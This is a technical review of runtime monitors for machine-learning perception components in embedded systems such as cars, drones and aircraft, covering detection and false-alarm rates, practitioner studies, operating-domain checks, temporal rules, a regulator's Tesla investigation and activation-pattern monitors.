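# Runtime monitoring of machine-learning components in embedded systems: conditions, confidence measures and overhead

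## What a runtime monitor does and why engineers find it hard to specify

A runtime monitor observes a machine-learning (ML) component while it operates and decides whether the rest of the system should use the component's results. The behaviour of an ML component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, comes from training data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Many ML components run in embedded systems, the computers built into cars, aircraft, robots and small sensors. An embedded computer has a fixed processor, fixed memory and often a tight power budget, and it must usually deliver results by a deadline.

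A camera behind a car's windscreen might, for example, send thirty images a second to a neural network, which returns a box around each pedestrian it finds, with a score between 0 and 1. The braking function uses the boxes. A monitor runs beside the network and examines the incoming image, the numbers inside the network, or the boxes and scores that come out. If the image is too dark, or the internal numbers look unlike those from images that the network handled well in testing, the monitor rejects the result. The car then switches to a fallback, which may be slowing down, relying on another sensor or handing over to the driver. If the monitor accepts the result, the braking function uses it as normal. The monitor repeats this check for every image.

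Engineers of cloud services use "monitoring" to mean collecting statistics on a deployed model over days or weeks, looking for changes in the data and retraining the model when its accuracy drops. Their monitors alert a person who can investigate, but the monitor in the car has to act on a single image without consulting anyone.

### Written rules and learned functions

Monitors are much older than machine learning. A conventional monitor checks a written rule. In an electric motor controller, for instance, the rule may be that torque must never exceed a stated limit. The monitor compares the torque with the limit and cuts the current if the torque is higher. The rule determines in advance what the monitor should do in every case, so engineers can test the monitor against it.

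The obvious rule for monitoring the pedestrian detector, "raise an alarm when the network has missed a pedestrian", requires the monitor to locate pedestrians, which is the network's own task. Engineers trained a network because they could not describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and they face the same obstacle when they write the monitor.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) draw a similar contrast in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. When a system without ML has a clear safety specification, the monitor acts as an alarm for unsafe behaviour. When developers have only samples, the monitor has to predict from them whether the current input is safe, and the prediction may be wrong. They ask that the monitor be conservative, with a provable guarantee, and as accurate as possible.

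They do not treat learned components as beyond all specification. For object detection in images, they consider a limit on the error rate relatively straightforward to state. Their definition of that rate also helps to locate the difficulty. Let N(x) be the network's answer to input x, f(x) the correct answer, and O(x) the probability that x occurs in operation. The error rate is then

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x),

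where the bracketed term equals 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. This matches the probability of failure on a random demand, a reliability measure in the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508. During development, people label images by hand and so supply f(x), and a team can estimate G from a labelled sample. On the road nobody supplies f(x). The monitor has to guess the value of the bracket for one image, using stand-ins such as brightness or a score. A requirement that G stay below one per cent gives no hint as to which stand-in to use, or at what value to raise the alarm.

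Written rules are still useful for monitoring the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues want to combine information from two kinds of monitor. Monitors on the ML component mainly detect inputs unlike the training data, while system-level monitors evaluate predefined conditions on data that pass through defined interfaces. The system can ignore an alarm about a mislabelled object if the correct label would lead to the same control decision.

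### Four outcomes and two true positive rates

The component's result is either correct or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The table below shows these outcomes with invented numbers. Suppose the detector checks 1,000 images for a pedestrian in the car's path, and 200 of the images contain one. The detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of those 200 images and wrongly reports one in 40 of the other 800, so it is wrong on 60 images.

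| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component correct | 893 (correct result used) | 47 (correct result lost) | 940 |
| Component wrong | 15 (error gets through) | 45 (error caught) | 60 |

The monitor's detection rate is the share of the network's errors that it rejects, here 45 of 60, or 75 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that it rejects, 47 of 940, or 5 per cent. Three other figures are shares of all 1,000 inputs: the safety gain is the errors caught (4.5 per cent), the residual hazard is the errors let through (1.5 per cent), and the availability cost is the correct results rejected (4.7 per cent). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate of 6 per cent, the G of the formula above, because the monitor accepts or rejects the network's results but does not make the network more accurate.

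The phrase "true positive rate" has two meanings here. The monitor's true positive rate is its detection rate of 75 per cent, where a positive is an error by the component. The component's true positive rate counts pedestrians as positives, and is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports and the monitor lets through. Without the monitor, this was 180 of 200, or 90 per cent. If 18 of the 47 lost results were correct reports of a pedestrian, it falls to 162 of 200, or 81 per cent. A safety engineer who says the true positive rate is good and a developer who says it has dropped may therefore both be right about the same device. If a stricter monitor rejects 54 of the 60 errors and 36 of the 180 correct reports, the monitor's rate rises to 90 per cent and the component's falls to 72 per cent.

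Bensalem and colleagues describe the far end of that scale as a monitor so restrictive that it raises a warning on every input. The monitored network is then safe but performs badly. Any claim about a monitor's detection rate therefore needs to include the component true positive rate.

The table doesn't show the consequences of each outcome, which depend on the fallback. If the car slows down after every rejection, rejecting a correct detection makes the trip somewhat longer. If the software merely discards the rejected box and the car drives on, rejecting a correct detection has the same effect as missing the pedestrian. A monitor that checks only the boxes the detector reports also cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no box to reject.

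### What ten practitioners reported

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on ML for critical applications, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The companies were a telecommunications firm and a carmaker with more than 10,000 employees each, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a smaller Swedish firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices. Two interviewees were academic researchers who had previously worked with ML in industry. The others included developers, a requirements engineer, a data scientist and a functional safety manager.

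The researchers extracted 117 statements about specifying training data and 77 about specifying monitors, and sorted them into 17 themes in six groups. A focus group of thirteen people, three of whom had also given interviews, discussed the themes. Two researchers who had not done the first round of coding then assigned the statements to the themes.

Five interviewees had difficulty defining metrics for a monitor to check. One of them, F, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, asked whether a confidence score, an accuracy score or something else would establish that a classification was right. The safety manager, J, accepted that confidence was important but asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Confidence here means a number, computed at runtime, that should show how far a prediction can be trusted. An engineer can set the alarm threshold at 0.8, but that threshold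 has no safety meaning until someone has measured how often results above 0.8 are correct. Agreement between confidence scores and the measured rate of correct results is called calibration.

Four interviewees described the ML model as a black box. In conventional safety work, engineers model how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails, which shows them where to put checks. They cannot build such a failure model without access to the inside of the network. F added that when the system misbehaves, F's team cannot tell whether classification, planning or execution was at fault. Some of this opacity is commercial, because F's supplier does not want to disclose the details.

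Overhead is a separate group with three themes: limited resources, timing and the loss of true positives. F said that a car has little computing power to spare, so a monitor must use very little memory and computation, and might even need a separate device. Heyn and colleagues add that a monitor on such hardware can compromise timing requirements. F also observed that requiring a result to pass a "second opinion" is good for safety but lowers the true positive rate (the component true positive rate, in the terms used above) and reduces the performance of the whole system.

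The last group concerns safety standards. Interviewees said that companies often make the system safe with a conventional monitor around the model, but B, a function developer, objected to relying on it alone: "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety." J pointed out that when a safety-critical monitor shares a computer with a less critical ML model, engineers must achieve freedom from interference, which means that a fault in the model cannot make the monitor fail through shared memory, time or communication.

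Heyn and colleagues then looked for links between the themes. They found that protecting intellectual property leads to a lack of access to inner states, and so to a lack of failure models. They also linked unclear metrics to unclear confidence, and scarce resources to missed deadlines. The extended version of the study, published in 2024, adds a link between resting the whole safety case on the monitor and losing true positives. This is plausible, since a monitor that is solely responsible for safety has to be strict, and a strict monitor discards more good results. But the researchers drew these links from the wording of the interviews, not from measurements. Their conclusion that a team cannot relate confidence to performance without insight into the model's state seems too strong, because a team that receives the confidence score from its supplier can compare it with labelled outcomes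 without inspecting the network.

Four recommendations follow from the 2023 interviews:

- Companies should avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, because it hides the inner states of the model.
- Engineers should relate confidence measures to clearly defined performance metrics before a monitor uses them.
- Companies should replace ingrained habits of data selection with a systematic process that connects the data to the requirements.
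- Engineers should divide the safety requirements between model and monitor, so that the monitor might become smaller, faster and less restrictive.

The fourth recommendation bears most directly on embedded hardware. The researchers acknowledge a drawback, which is that safety requirements on the model may bring new requirements on its training data. They offer the recommendation as a starting point for research and did not test it. The extended version adds a fifth recommendation, to connect all these problems to decisions about the system's architecture.

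The interviews support some of these findings better than others. The finding that engineers lack clear conditions to check is based on five of the ten interviewees, while the concern about lost true positives comes only from interviewee F, who gave no figure for how far the true positive rate fell. F also supplies five of the eight quotations in the 2023 account of monitoring; J supplies two and B one. The researchers had to rely on contacts inside the companies to propose interviewees. A study like this can show that a problem exists in some firms, but not how common it is.

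### The follow-up survey of six experts

For the extended version, the researchers asked six experts in requirements engineering (working out and writing down what a system must do) to rate each of the study's conclusions on a five-point scale. They did this on 24 November 2023 at a meeting of another research project, on requirements for automotive perception. Three of the experts worked in industry, one in academia and two in both. None chose "strongly disagree" for any of the statements below.

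| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are needed to identify conditions for runtime checks | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Methods are needed to find checks that do not harm system performance | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Relate confidence measures to performance metrics | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide safety requirements between model and monitor to ease hardware limits | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
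| Avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcome ingrained habits of data selection | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All six experts agreed on the need for conditions and on tying confidence to performance. Support was weaker on the points involving overhead. Two experts were neutral on the need for checks that preserve the system's performance, and three were neutral on dividing the safety requirements. A neutral answer may mean doubt, or only that the expert had never run a monitor on a constrained device, and the rating scale doesn't distinguish the two. The experts rated whether a research need or a piece of advice was sound, but did not report whether they had seen a monitor discard correct detections, so F's observation still rests on one person's account. Their agreement that better requirements methods are needed is also unsurprising, since they specialize in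 requirements.

### Surveys and reviews of 2025 and 2026

A later study, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries about monitoring ML systems in general. Respondents found monitoring tools complicated to set up and alert thresholds particularly difficult to choose. They also said that monitoring strains resources and causes alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because there are too many. The survey agrees with the Heyn interviews that limits are hard to set, and it draws on a far larger group. It is weak evidence about cars or small devices, though, because cloud infrastructure made up 44 per cent of the deployment environments that respondents named, and edge platforms such as mobile devices only 6 per cent. Storage was the resource under most strain,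 because logs and metrics pile up, whereas F worried about processor time and memory in a vehicle. Alert fatigue is also a problem for people who read alarms, whereas a false alarm in the car takes a correct detection away from the braking function.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a "multivocal" review of published solutions, meaning that it covers grey literature such as tool documentation and company blogs as well as academic papers. Naveed and colleagues selected 136 studies, 100 academic and 36 grey, from 9,147 search results. They write that practitioners lack systematic methods for specifying monitoring requirements and typically decide what to monitor from past incidents, intuition or trial and error. In several of the studies, engineers had to configure thresholds by hand, and some of the solutions were too resource-intensive to scale.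 The review supports the Heyn study on unclear conditions and, more loosely, on overhead.

Naveed and colleagues found little industrial evidence on whether the solutions work. Only 13.2 per cent of the studies counted as evaluation research, the category for industrial evaluations and studies with practitioners. Another 52.9 per cent relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or academic case studies, and 23.5 per cent proposed a solution without evaluating it. The review does cover embedded applications: 26 per cent of the academic studies concerned cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. But it excluded papers that only present a technique for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those from the training distribution. Many monitors that could judge a single camera image are described in such papers, so the review's percentages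 do not describe them well.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is a newer review with a narrower focus on systems in production. It covers 94 sources, 78 of which present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Existing tools largely automate observing a system and detecting problems, while people still do much of the work of configuring the monitor and responding to what it finds. Configuration includes deciding what to check and where to set the limit, the same step on which half of the Heyn interviewees were stuck.

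*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also reports, in its summary of earlier work, that interview studies keep finding monitoring to be a significant challenge and that a questionnaire study found tool support limited. The agreement among these papers is a little less broad than their number suggests, because the 91-person survey and the two reviews share five authors. The papers agree mainly that monitors are hard to specify and configure. Neither the survey nor the 2025 review gives a figure for how many correct detections an embedded system loses because of a monitor, so F's complaint is about as well supported as it was in 2023.

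## Turning operating conditions into checks on the input

Half of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed had difficulty deciding what a monitor should measure. They can start with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the ML component is designed to work. The ODD of a pedestrian detector might be daylight, dry weather and speeds below 50 km/h. A monitor can check these conditions without having to detect pedestrians.

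### From a condition to a rule

A device cannot test a condition such as "daylight" directly, so engineers have to turn it into a calculation. They choose a signal that the device can measure and that changes with the condition, such as average image brightness. They set a limit on the signal, say 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then write a rule for what the device does when the signal crosses the limit, such as "reject the image if brightness is below 0.2" or "hand over to the driver if brightness stays below 0.2 for two seconds".

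Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) went through these steps for a drone at the German Aerospace Center in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The drone stood in for an air taxi, and its onboard neural network searched camera images of the landing site for people, who were represented by mannequins. The team followed guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its ML component.

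| Condition | Whole aircraft | Neural network | Signal | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite altitude minus terrain height from a map | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Velocity from the flight controller | Fast flight blurs the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Attitude of the aircraft | People look different from the side |
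| Place | Airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position | The background stays uniform |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No direct limit | Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges in the image | Darkness or haze hides detail |

The network's limits are narrower than the aircraft's, so the drone can fly within its permitted conditions while the monitor rejects every image. Torens and colleagues set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. EASA's definition also allows the range of one parameter to depend on another, which separate limits for each parameter cannot express. For example, a speed of 10 m/s might be harmless at noon but blur the image at dusk, when the camera needs a longer exposure.

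Over twelve flights the camera recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them by hand. In this sample, 74 per cent of the network's boxes matched a mannequin (precision), and the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins (recall). In the images inside the ODD, precision was 96 per cent and recall 87 per cent. The size of this improvement depends partly on how many flights the team deliberately made outside the limits, for example at 80 m, at 15 m/s and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The 87 per cent recall also excludes every mannequin in the rejected images. The component true positive rate counts all the mannequins, and filtering cannot raise it above the original 51 per cent because filtering only removes detections.

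The drone can measure its altitude, but image brightness is a stand-in for the light conditions that affect the network. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) calls such stand-ins surrogates. Its procedure for designing monitors starts from the system's requirements, then identifies the inputs, intermediate results and outputs where something could threaten a requirement. Engineers put monitors only at those points, because checking every requirement everywhere would take too much computation.

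### What average brightness misses

Torens and colleagues compute brightness by converting the image to grey and averaging the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. With n pixels and grey values g₁ to gₙ,

B = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / (255 · n).

The table applies a minimum of 0.2 to four street scenes with invented pixel values.

| Scene | Grey values | Brightness | Monitor | Is the pedestrian visible? |
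|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast day | Spread evenly from 50 to 200 | 0.49 | Accepts | Yes |
| Dense fog | All between 120 and 136 | 0.50 | Accepts | No |
| Night, pedestrian under a street lamp | 90% of pixels at 15, 10% at 180 | 0.12 | Rejects | Yes |
| Low sun ahead, pedestrian in the glare | 40% at 255, 60% at 40 | 0.49 | Accepts | No |

The monitor classifies the overcast day correctly and the other three scenes incorrectly. Fog removes the contrast between the pedestrian and the road without changing the average brightness. In the night scene, the lamp lights the only part of the image that matters, but the dark remainder pulls the average below the limit. In the low-sun scene, saturated pixels hide the pedestrian, but the shadows bring the average back to an ordinary value. A maximum brightness would not help, because any maximum below 0.49 would also reject the overcast day. Rueß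 and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give lens flare as an example of how physical properties of the environment can mislead a sensor.

Engineers could divide the image into tiles and measure the contrast in each. Fog would show up as low contrast everywhere, and glare as a group of saturated tiles. But a tile of empty road or clear sky also has low contrast, so they would still have to decide which tiles matter.

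The effect of dirt on a camera lens can depend on its position. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) reports a NASA analysis of neural networks that use images from a camera on an unmanned aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. In a flight simulator, He and Schumann blocked a small part of the image, as dirt on the lens would, and varied the position of the patch. One network performed very well overall but could not keep the aircraft on course when the patch covered certain places. Another performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. A check on average brightness would barely distinguish a harmless patch from a critical one of the same size.

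Torens and colleagues added three further image properties, after interviewing experts on environment perception. Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces. Entropy stands in for contrast:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. Dividing H by 8, the maximum for 256 grey values, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. An image in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0. For edge content, a Laplace filter responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, and the monitor calculates the share of pixels where the response is at least 25 out of 255.

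Brightness, saturation and entropy depend only on how many pixels have each value. Randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels would leave all three unchanged, although nobody could recognise anything in the result. Edge content would change, because it depends on differences between neighbouring pixels.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to simulate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed in about the same range as on flights without tape. The highest edge value with tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so any limit between these values separates the two groups. This was an easy case, with a heavy blur and an airfield as background. A thin film of grease might leave more edges in the image, and smooth concrete might have few edges even through a clean lens.

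### ODD, OOD and OMS monitoring

Even a sharp, well-lit image can defeat the network, and a blurred one may cause it no trouble. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain this by distinguishing three regions in the space of all possible inputs:

- The ODD region contains the inputs that meet the stated operating conditions.
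- The in-distribution region contains the inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD).
- The model scope contains the inputs on which the network is right. In the notation of the error-rate formula, these are the inputs x for which N(x) = f(x). Everything else is out-of-model-scope (OMS).

Engineers choose the ODD and write it down. The in-distribution region depends on the data they collected. The model scope is specific to one network, so it can change when they retrain. Nobody can map the model scope completely, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input.

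The regions overlap, as the following invented examples for a pedestrian detector show. Its ODD is city streets in daylight.

| Input | In the ODD? | Like the training data? | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on a zebra crossing at noon | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Adult half hidden by a van, as in many training images | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Adult in a carnival costume, with no costumes in the training data | Yes | No | Right |
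| Person carrying a large mirror, with nothing similar in the training data | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Adult on an unlit road at night | No | No | Right or wrong |

A network can be right on inputs outside its training distribution if the features it relies on are still present. If the detector relies on the shape of legs against the road, a carnival hat makes no difference. Dario and colleagues call this generalisation. A network can also be wrong inside the distribution, because training reduces the average error over many examples without eliminating the error on each one. Some familiar scenes also contain too little information for a confident answer, as when only a person's elbow is visible. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the network, are also known to cause such errors, but Dario and colleagues note that engineers can rarely find the cause of a given error.

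In theory, the in-distribution region can also extend beyond the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw it entirely inside the ODD because aviation authorities recommend collecting training data to match the ODD. However, only about 64 per cent of the images in their own runway training set met their stated ODD.

Each region has its own kind of monitor. ODD monitors check operating conditions against written rules, often using extra sensors, and OOD monitors compare the input with the training data. OMS monitors check the network's internal values or outputs for signs of an error. Many papers also use "OOD detection" for methods that examine internal values. Dario and colleagues classify those methods as OMS monitoring, because an unusual internal value may come from a strange input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

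The ODD of their runway detector requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset has no weather information. The ODD monitor could therefore check only the aircraft's position and attitude, leaving the OOD monitor to detect fog.

### Limits learned from training images

Nobody can write down from first principles how much edge content a usable runway image has. The method of Torens and colleagues takes the limits from the training images instead. The software computes the four properties for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each property. A beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with a height proportional to

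x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1),

where the numbers a and b determine where the curve peaks and how wide it is. Engineers then choose a quantile, for example 1 per cent, and treat the values beyond it as too rare in the training data for the network to be trusted there. During operation, the monitor computes the same properties for each new image. In the simplest version, it rejects the image if any one of them is too extreme.

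Each limit looks mild, but together they can reject many images. Let p₁ to pₖ be the shares of normal images that k separate limits reject. The union bound states that

P(at least one rejection) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

If each of the four properties has a lower and an upper limit, and each limit cuts off 1 per cent of normal images, then each property rejects 2 per cent and the four checks together reject at most 8 per cent. The actual share depends on how much the rejections overlap. It is 2 per cent if the same images fail all four checks, and 7.8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴) if the checks are independent. At thirty images a second, 7.8 per cent is an average of more than two rejected images a second in normal conditions. With twenty independent properties, the share would rise to 33 per cent.

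An engineer who wants to reject at most 2 per cent of normal images in total can divide that 2 per cent among the limits, which allows 0.25 per cent for each end of each property. Each limit then depends on very few images. Dario and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for runway images using 6,410 training images, and 0.25 per cent of those is 16 images. The training images came from only 22 runways, so a few unusual scenes could determine where a limit falls.

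Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average while allowing for properties that tend to rise and fall together. For two properties x and y, both measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r, the distance D is given by

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

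Suppose entropy and edge content have a correlation of 0.9. An image in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. If entropy is 1.5 standard deviations above average and edge content is 1.5 below, as might happen with a blurred lens, the distance is 6.7. A cut-off of 3 would reject only the second image, although neither property is extreme by itself. Torens and colleagues describe the choice of cut-off as a trade-off, because a stricter one should improve the network's results on the accepted images but leaves the system without a result more often.

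Dario and colleagues applied four separate limits to 2,212 test images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The monitor rejected 19.1 per cent of the images, well above the 8 per cent that the union bound allows for their example quantile of 1 per cent. The bound holds only for images that follow the fitted distributions, but the test images showed new runways, and some lay outside the ODD.

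The rejections also had little to do with the network's mistakes. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. According to their figures, the monitor rejected 20 per cent of the images the network got wrong and 19 per cent of those it got right, so rejecting images at random would have done almost as well. The ODD monitor for position and attitude was only slightly better, at 23 and 20 per cent. Torens and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from ODD limits, but their drone had flown far outside those limits.

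Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images artificially, at three levels of severity. Three of the results at the middle level show how much depends on the type of damage:

| Damage | Network's error rate | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |

The monitor rejected every defocused image. It also rejected most of the foggy ones, although the network was right on about three quarters of them. Frosted blur left the four properties close enough to normal that the monitor missed most of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare in practice. Their ODD excludes fog, so a monitor meant to enforce the ODD is right to reject foggy images even when the network is right about them. If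 the monitor is meant to catch errors, most of those rejections are false alarms.

This also qualifies advice from Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues. They suggest that developers may be able to verify a correctness monitor by testing whether it recognises artificially altered data as OOD, which is easier than measuring the network's accuracy on every plausible input. The runway monitor would get a perfect score in such a test on defocused images, but the test would not reveal that the monitor hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on undamaged images.

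### Conditions that extend over time

A single dark image may only mean that the car has passed under a bridge, while ten seconds of darkness suggest a tunnel or nightfall. Engineers can express this difference in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". He and Schumann use it for the runway system, with a monitor called R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) that evaluates temporal formulas while the aircraft moves. It reads signals from the camera software, the neural network, the navigation system and the aircraft once a second.

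One of the rules concerns an aircraft that is already well to the right of the centreline. Let c be its distance from the centreline in metres, with positive values to the right, and h its heading error, which is positive when the aircraft points further right. For a limit θ, the rule is

¬□[10 s] (c > θ ∧ h > 0).

The box means "at every moment of the last ten seconds", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The aircraft must not be both far to the right and pointing further right for ten seconds without a break, because it might leave the runway. A device that takes one reading a second can check this with a counter that goes up by one whenever both conditions hold and returns to zero when either fails. The device raises the alarm when the counter reaches ten.

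He and Schumann build a similar tolerance into their other requirements, because they would otherwise get too many false alarms. If R is a requirement and d a short period, the monitor checks ¬□[d] ¬R, which means that R must not be false throughout the whole of d. The rules apply only while the tracking system is active. Those on operating conditions and camera faults include the following:

- The brightness of the camera image must stay between a lower and an upper limit.
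- The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 local time.
- An obstruction must not remain for long in certain areas of the image.
- If dirt appears in an area where the current network is sensitive, the system must switch to the less sensitive network.
- The system must not switch back and forth too often between a network and a fallback.

With a ten-second tolerance, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 200 m before the monitor reacts. A counter that resets when the image becomes acceptable can also miss an intermittent fault. If the image is too dark for nine seconds, acceptable for one and too dark for another nine, a ten-second rule never triggers. Counting the bad images within a moving window avoids this problem. In the drone project, Torens and colleagues give the pilot a count of the images outside the ODD over the last 30 seconds, which can be used to decide whether to abort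 the flight.

Torens and colleagues wrote the limits for altitude, speed and camera angle in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. In a stream language, an engineer defines new sequences of values from incoming ones and attaches alarms to them. For example, the engineer could set a limit on a running average of the brightness readings. The drone's monitor also restarted a timer at each waypoint, and on one flight the timer showed that the drone took too long to reach the fourth waypoint.

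He and Schumann print most of the limits in their formulas as the symbol θ, without values, so the formulas are not yet precise. They also report no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the complete set of rules. Their work is therefore a better guide to writing such conditions than to how well the conditions work.

### Learning the boundary from failures

Many of the limits in the runway system come from simulated test runs. He and Schumann used a tool called SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), which builds a statistical model of where the system works and where it fails. It uses this model to choose the next test, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Choosing tests well saves a lot of time because each simulated run takes about three minutes. One result was a safe region of starting positions and headings, within which the estimated deviation from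 the centreline stays below 40 feet. R2U2 checks this region as a simple shape, such as an ellipse.

The time-of-day rule shows how such limits differ from those fitted to training data. All the network's training images were from 9 a.m. In simulation, the system performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. A limit fitted to the times of the training images would have confined the system to 9 a.m. The limit based on simulated failures allowed a window of five and a half hours, most of it outside the conditions of the training data. However, this limit may be in the wrong place if the simulated shadows or reflections differ from real ones.

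In the runway system, people still wrote the rules and used the simulations to find the numbers. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes learning the monitor itself. The monitor takes a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave its ODD. It treats the ML component as a black box, so it does not need the internal values that F's supplier would not disclose. When a candidate monitor gets cases wrong, the learning software adds these counterexamples to the data and learns an improved monitor.

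EASA defines the ODD as the conditions for which engineers designed the component, whereas the paper defines it as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. Engineers can write down EASA's ODD before they build anything, but they have to discover the paper's through tests. A monitor that learns the paper's ODD may detect combinations of conditions that nobody thought to list. However, the monitor is another learned component, and it can make mistakes in situations that were missing from its own training runs.

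### Tesla's detection of reduced camera visibility

An investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns input monitoring in cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

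NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes, partly to assess whether the system's engineering controls could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare and airborne obscurants (which would include fog and dust), or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

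Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The opening document estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected, up from 2,410,002 in the preliminary evaluation. As of March 2026 the agency had raised concerns about the system but had not concluded that it was defective.

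The agency's documents do not describe which signals or limits Tesla uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system lacked a suitable signal for glare, had incorrectly set limits or warned the driver too late. They also cannot calculate a detection rate from the nine crashes, because a timely warning that prevents a crash produces no crash report, and NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused crashes to be under-reported.

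## Checks on the model's internal values and outputs

The image-property monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runways rejected the network's right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, because it never examined what the network did with the image. A monitor with access to the network's internal values can examine this, but it also has no specification to check against. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that labelled data usually replace a specification in camera-based perception. The monitor can then only check the network indirectly, for example by comparing the network's current internal values with those it produced on the training data.

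A neural network computes its answer in layers of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, which is an input to the next layer. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one image is called the activation vector. Most monitors observe a layer close to the network's output, on the assumption that images of the same class produce similar vectors there and images of different classes produce different ones.

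### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each neuron's output to one bit. The networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" (1) if its output is above zero and "off" (0) otherwise, so a layer with outputs 2.1, 0, 0.4 and 0 has the pattern 1010.

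After training, the software runs the training images through the network again and, for each image the network classifies correctly, adds the pattern to a set for that class. In operation, it looks up each new pattern in the set for the predicted class and raises a warning if the pattern is missing.

Exact matching would be too strict because a layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and a training set covers very few of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a small Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ) of a stored pattern. If 001 is stored and the allowed distance is 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, it accepts 41 patterns for each stored pattern at distance 1 and 821 (1 + 40 + 780) at distance 2.

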